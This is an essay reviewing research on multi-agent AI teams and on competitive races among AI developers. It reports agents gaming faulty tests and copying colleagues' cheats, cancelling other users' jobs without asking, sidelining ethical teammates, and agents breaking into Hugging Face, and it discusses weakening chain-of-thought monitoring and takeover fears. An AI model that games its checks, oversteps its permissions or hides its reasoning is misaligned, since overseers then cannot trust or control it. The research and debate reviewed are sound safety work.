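Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that work for the same organisation. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they had teams of agents and single agents write consulting proposals on problems that real companies had solved illegally. One client wanted to raise a bank's profits; the lender Countrywide had raised its own through discriminatory lending.

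Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that served the client's business goals better than a single agent's did, but scored 2.9 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, but it was still 2.3 points without the refusals. Some team members raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Refusal by one member does little to restrain an organisation if the others can work around it, though a human employee could at least go to a journalist or a regulator.

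The gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks with the newer Opus 4.5. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap in the two GPT models they tried, one of which scored badly even when it worked alone.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this task if the program missed it. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so even a perfectly accurate program that stayed within it would have missed half the cases. Catching 27 cases, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

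The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The gap was 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

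Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Each programmer looked after one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, and to fix it when they did. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

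This result is the clearest evidence that an organisation can behave worse than its members, since the model was the same in both conditions. The failure differs from DuPont's because the agents often didn't know what their program would do to patients, while DuPont's executives knew about the water. A programmer who keeps to her own part of a project is usually doing what her employer wants, and developers have good reason for training AI agents to respect the limits of a task.

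### One agent for each user

Agents working for different people may also have to share a resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a team in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings, including researchers sharing a computing budget and patients seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.

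In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted more work done than the shared budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, one agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for separate agents that couldn't. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Those runs usually produced more value overall, though possibly at the expense of the people whose jobs were cancelled.

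The single agent, which resembles Lange's planner, outperformed the separate agents. But the experiment removed the difficulty that Hayek thought most important, because every user told the agent what they needed and there were never more than sixteen users. The separate agents were not a market either, because nobody owned a share of the budget or could sell it, so there were no prices to show which jobs were worth the most. The results are evidence about sharing a common resource without rules, and a market in computing time might have done better.

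The clinic came closer to Hayek's problem, because in half its scenarios the facts about a patient arrived in several separate calls. In these scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents booked the patient in time and rebooked whoever was displaced in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for a single agent. Missing information was not the main reason for the teams' failures, since in 80% of them at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, but no agent booked the appointment.

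Another problem is that identical agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread themselves over the available capacity. For a model called Sol, giving each agent a different arbitrary number raised the average number of jobs completed from 6 to 7.25 out of 8, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Human groups may need less help avoiding this problem because people already differ from one another.

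### Cheating that spreads

Bad conduct can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told them not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve, but some wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

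When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated once they had seen a colleague's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody's work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect could also persist after the record was cleared. On the next problem, where the record was blank, 70% of agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

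Some of the cheating had little to do with the group. A third of the team members cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read the same sentence.

The method's spread depended on other agents but didn't require competition, since nobody lost anything if a colleague succeeded. The agents could see a working method, and the label suggested that it was allowed. Alchian listed imitation as one way profitable habits spread among firms, and here imitation spread the method without any firm having to fail.

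Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Alignment work on a single model can therefore stop cheating from spreading in this way, at least on these tasks. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

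### Remedies borrowed from human organisations

Many of the remedies that researchers tried are familiar from offices and regulators:

| Remedy | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A safety lead who may change anyone's work, plus a written safety document | Srinivasan and colleagues | Mostly restored the single agent's level of safety |
| Review by colleagues or by the manager | Srinivasan and colleagues | Unreliable, even when reviewers looked for safety problems |
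| Making every programmer responsible for safety | Srinivasan and colleagues | Unreliable |
| A team leader for the shared computing budget | Paliskara and colleagues | Helped in teams of every size |
| Letting only a leader place a shared order | Paliskara and colleagues | Made almost no difference |
| A reviewer who rejects cheating | Vaid | 34% of agents who saw the cheat still copied it |
| A warning from an honest colleague | Vaid | Worked well, unless the cheat had already been accepted |

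Responsibility can still be diffused when every agent is made responsible, because each can assume that another will act. The safety lead had both the duty to check the whole program and the power to change it. In the consulting tasks, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect. In the sepsis task, group chat helped two of the more capable models somewhat, but not reliably.

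Having a leader does not help if the leader lacks the right information. In one setting in *Worse Together*, agents often placed a shared food order or booked a trip before reading messages about what the others wanted. When Opus 5 teams that had failed tried again, they honoured the request in 46% of cases without any change and in 47% when only a leader could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. At the clinic, stricter instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The instructions required every agent to book urgent patients that day, act on what relatives reported and finish the booking before ending the call.

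Agents were more likely to ignore a warning once a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. A later audit helped somewhat, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that the audit had reversed the acceptance. Danzig's proposal to audit machines like junior officials would therefore work best if the audit came before other agents could see the work.

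All these remedies need someone who can set the rules for every agent. An employer can appoint a safety lead for its own team, but rival sellers have no common employer. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of AI firms colluded no less when their instructions forbade it, but did collude less when the ban was enforced from outside. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction not to collude, so a ban may be enough for some models, though a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give its agent that instruction.

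## AI companies, competition and the call to align the economy first (2026)

Neither rival sellers nor the companies that build their AI agents have a common employer who could set rules for all the agents. In 2026 several writers concluded that AI will not serve people well while its makers are subject to the pressures of an economy that doesn't. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They work on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue well-being within environmental limits instead of continual growth in national income. They argue that aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economy with those values.

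Their case has five parts. First, AI is improving very fast, with the length of the tasks that models can complete doubling about every seven months. Second, Silicon Valley has taken up "effective accelerationism", the belief that technology should not be constrained and that markets can be trusted to guide it. Third, growth driven by AI could harm the environment even if AI saves resources. For example, a data centre that halved its energy use per answer would still use 50% more energy if customers then asked for three times as many answers. Fourth, AI may replace workers and enrich its owners. Fifth, it may take over work that people value. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, on estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying, but on estimates from 2023 that pattern had weakened or even reversed.

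Much of this would be true of an AI that did exactly what its owner asked. The weakest step is the claim about the AI's own goals, that developers in an economy devoted to endless growth would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models to imitate text, please human raters and complete tasks, and they don't use national income as a reward. Commercial motives affect which tasks developers reward and how firms instruct the finished model. But a firm can quickly rewrite its instructions, so bad instructions don't show that the model itself has learned to pursue growth.

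### Enough instead of more

O'Neill and colleagues want AI developers to replace optimising with satisficing, which means reaching an adequate level of several things at once without pushing any to an extreme. In the social network example from 2021, maximising revenue and engagement drove diversity and well-being to zero. A system that only needed to bring revenue and engagement to 5 each could stop there. Well-being could then be anywhere from 0 to about 7, so the targets would no longer force it to zero but wouldn't protect it either.

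Somebody therefore still has to list what matters. O'Neill and colleagues take their list from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with an inner ring of social minimums, such as health and education, and an outer ring of environmental limits. They think an AI told to keep humanity between the two rings is less likely to behave like a paperclip maximiser than one told to maximise national income. That seems right, although the AI might meet a threshold by falsifying the statistics.

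A company that stops growing once it has "enough" can lose customers to one that doesn't, so the proposal also needs rules that apply to every company. One such rule is a cap on the energy or computing power that data centres may use. Unlike a tax, which lets a company grow as long as it pays, a cap stops total use from rising even when efficiency improves. But it applies only to companies in countries that adopt it.

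O'Neill and colleagues also want to change who owns AI and have it governed as a commons, a shared resource controlled by several overlapping authorities instead of a single government or a market. The main laboratories could become non-profits, or governments could create an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The researchers favour specialised tools over agents that make decisions for people.

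Nick Couldry's article in Jacobin uses an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to link the pursuit of profit to the dangers of AI. In the essay, published on 6 September, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on checking its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down before answering. He still proposed only to pace recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because it was "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry considers this reasoning a symptom of capitalism, but a government that feared a rival state could reason in the same way. Couldry broadens his diagnosis by counting national competition among the economic ends that AI serves, but this also means that abolishing profit would not fully solve the problem.

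### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of rivalry in a way that could apply to governments as well as companies. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

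Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both reduce safety. A large µ increases it, because taking risks then helps less than being good at building AI.

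The following example uses two companies and illustrative numbers. It sets µ = 1 and e = 1, so each company regards the other's success as no better than a disaster.

| Company A's safety | Company B's safety | A's chance of winning | Value to A | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 68% | 0.54 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

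If company A cuts its precautions while B keeps its own, A gains and B's expected value falls from 0.50 to 0.32. B can raise it to 0.40 by making the same cut. The companies stop cutting when their precautions reach 0.5, because a further cut would hurt a company more through added danger than it would help through added speed. Each then expects half of what it would have had if both had been careful, much like the fish farmers in *Meditations on Moloch*. If each company valued the other's success half as much as its own, A's first cut would lower A's value from 0.75 to 0.70, so neither company would start cutting.

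The formulas for other cases give these chances of disaster, again with µ = 1:

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak needs to take risks to have much chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a safety of only 0.1.

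Adding teams can reduce the danger. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some precautions for their AI to work at all. If so, companies would keep the precautions that make a product reliable and cut those that mainly protect other people. Firms in Pinter's model likewise ignore the risk their AI adds for everyone else.

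### The call to slow down

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

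Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and alone. This is roughly what the race model predicts, because evaluators probably slow a company down very little, while a limit on progress would disadvantage any company that adopted it alone.

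*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress should be slower than it could be. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. It also reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, saw no need for new laws because "the market forces are already there". Nvidia sells chips for AI, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

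Musk had earlier suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models. In the race model, this could make matters worse, because the companies would learn how close their rivals were. Evaluators would avoid this problem if they reported on precautions without revealing capability. Rivals would also find it easier to keep an agreement if they could check each other's precautions.

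Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but in the race model a company has little reason to do so.

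Competition law exists because agreements between rivals usually hurt customers, as the AI sellers' high prices did in the experiments. The plaintiffs may well be right that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. But a disaster would also affect people who had never subscribed, as DuPont's pollution affected people who had never bought Teflon. A court that considered only subscribers would leave out most of the benefit of slowing down.

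Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work could begin without one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

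### Compelled or willing

The July statement, Pachocki's essay and Amodei's appeal all fit the view that competition forces AI companies to hurry. OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well. The company had been about to release the model but held it back because the model had failed alignment tests, so competition had left OpenAI at least some room to delay.

It is unclear how much slack OpenAI had. A model that fails alignment tests may also serve customers badly, so holding it back may have cost the company little. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The race model is about who builds a powerful AI first, and a company can withhold one model from customers while it continues to build the next. Couldry warned against counting on similar decisions under greater pressure, such as just before Anthropic's stock-market listing.

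Jacobin put the possible value of that listing at $2 trillion. The listing is poor evidence that competition forced the company to list, because a company that only wanted to get rich would raise the money just as readily as one that needed it for computing power to keep up in a race. OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027 (Ingham, 2026, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*), so competition had not forced every leading company to sell shares to the public in 2026. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors can lawfully put safety ahead of some profit. Public shareholders may make that harder, because they can sell their shares or vote against the board.

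In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. An agreement that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposal may still be right, because in the race model a company with a secure lead can also be the most careful.

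Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that competition can also improve safety. When people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon took more interest in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators is consistent with this. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, although that is the company's own account. This kind of competition should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see and that barely slow a company down. Amodei wants legislation for the rest, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

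### Whether the warnings are sincere

Some critics think the companies don't believe their own warnings. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that people who say their product could end humanity are also saying it deserves enormous investment. Others suspect the companies want rules that only large firms could meet. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both accusations.

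In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that people with nothing to sell are equally worried. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. To speak out, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

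Alexander also showed that some executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, when Amodei was working outside the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. This also counts against Ted Chiang's theory of projection, at least in Amodei's case.

There is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but someone can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit their own company. Alexander's argument also doesn't count against Couldry or O'Neill and colleagues, because they accept that the danger is real. Leigh Phillips accepts this too, and in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urged other socialists not to dismiss the danger.

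One of Alexander's stories even supports the view that competition makes AI companies less cautious. In 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit, Amodei worked there and hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

### Public ownership and the technical problem

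That episode suggests that turning laboratories into non-profits might not end the race. Governments might race too. In the race model, two national projects that regarded each other's success as a disaster would face a 50% risk if neither knew its own or the other's capability, only slightly lower than the 60% risk from five less hostile companies. A single international laboratory would end the race, as long as no country built a rival.

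Such a laboratory would still have to make its AI safe. A publicly owned model could also learn to conceal its reasoning, and the theorem about incomplete objectives applies whoever writes the objective. The race model leaves this problem out, because it assumes that a team which takes every precaution will always succeed. One can add it by supposing that even the best-known precautions sometimes fail. With the same two companies as before, each taking half of the possible precautions, the illustrative risks are:

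| | Best precautions fail 20% of the time | Best precautions fail 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Race continues | 60% | 85% |
| Race ends, but methods don't improve | 20% | 70% |
| Methods become perfect, but race continues | 50% | 50% |

Ending the race helps more in the first case, and better methods help more in the second. Neither is enough alone, so O'Neill and colleagues have good reason to call alignment an economic problem, but not to say that the economic part should be solved first.

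Changing who owns AI may also leave much of the technology unchanged. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticizes socialists for treating technologies such as language models as neutral equipment that better institutions can take over. If a public laboratory took over today's models and training methods, their faults would remain.

### How long reform would take

Even if a better economy would produce safer AI, it might arrive too late. Some of the evidence for this objection comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who calculate that AI would be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years if the present trend continued. The figure measures how long and difficult a task models can complete, and a system that can finish a task 1,000 times as long isn't necessarily 1,000 times as capable. But even a much slower trend could be too fast for a plan to replace growth as the purpose of national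 economies. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Thorstein Veblen's observation that institutions change more slowly than technology.

Reformers may have longer than this suggests. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, expect AI to take years or even decades to become part of people's lives, businesses and governments. That would leave time to deal with unemployment or inequality, but an accident inside a laboratory could happen long before most businesses had adopted the technology.

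Some of the remedies could also come much sooner than a new economic system. A government could require outside evaluators or cap the computing power used to train a model without first persuading voters to give up growth. Amodei thought that one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used that time to improve alignment.
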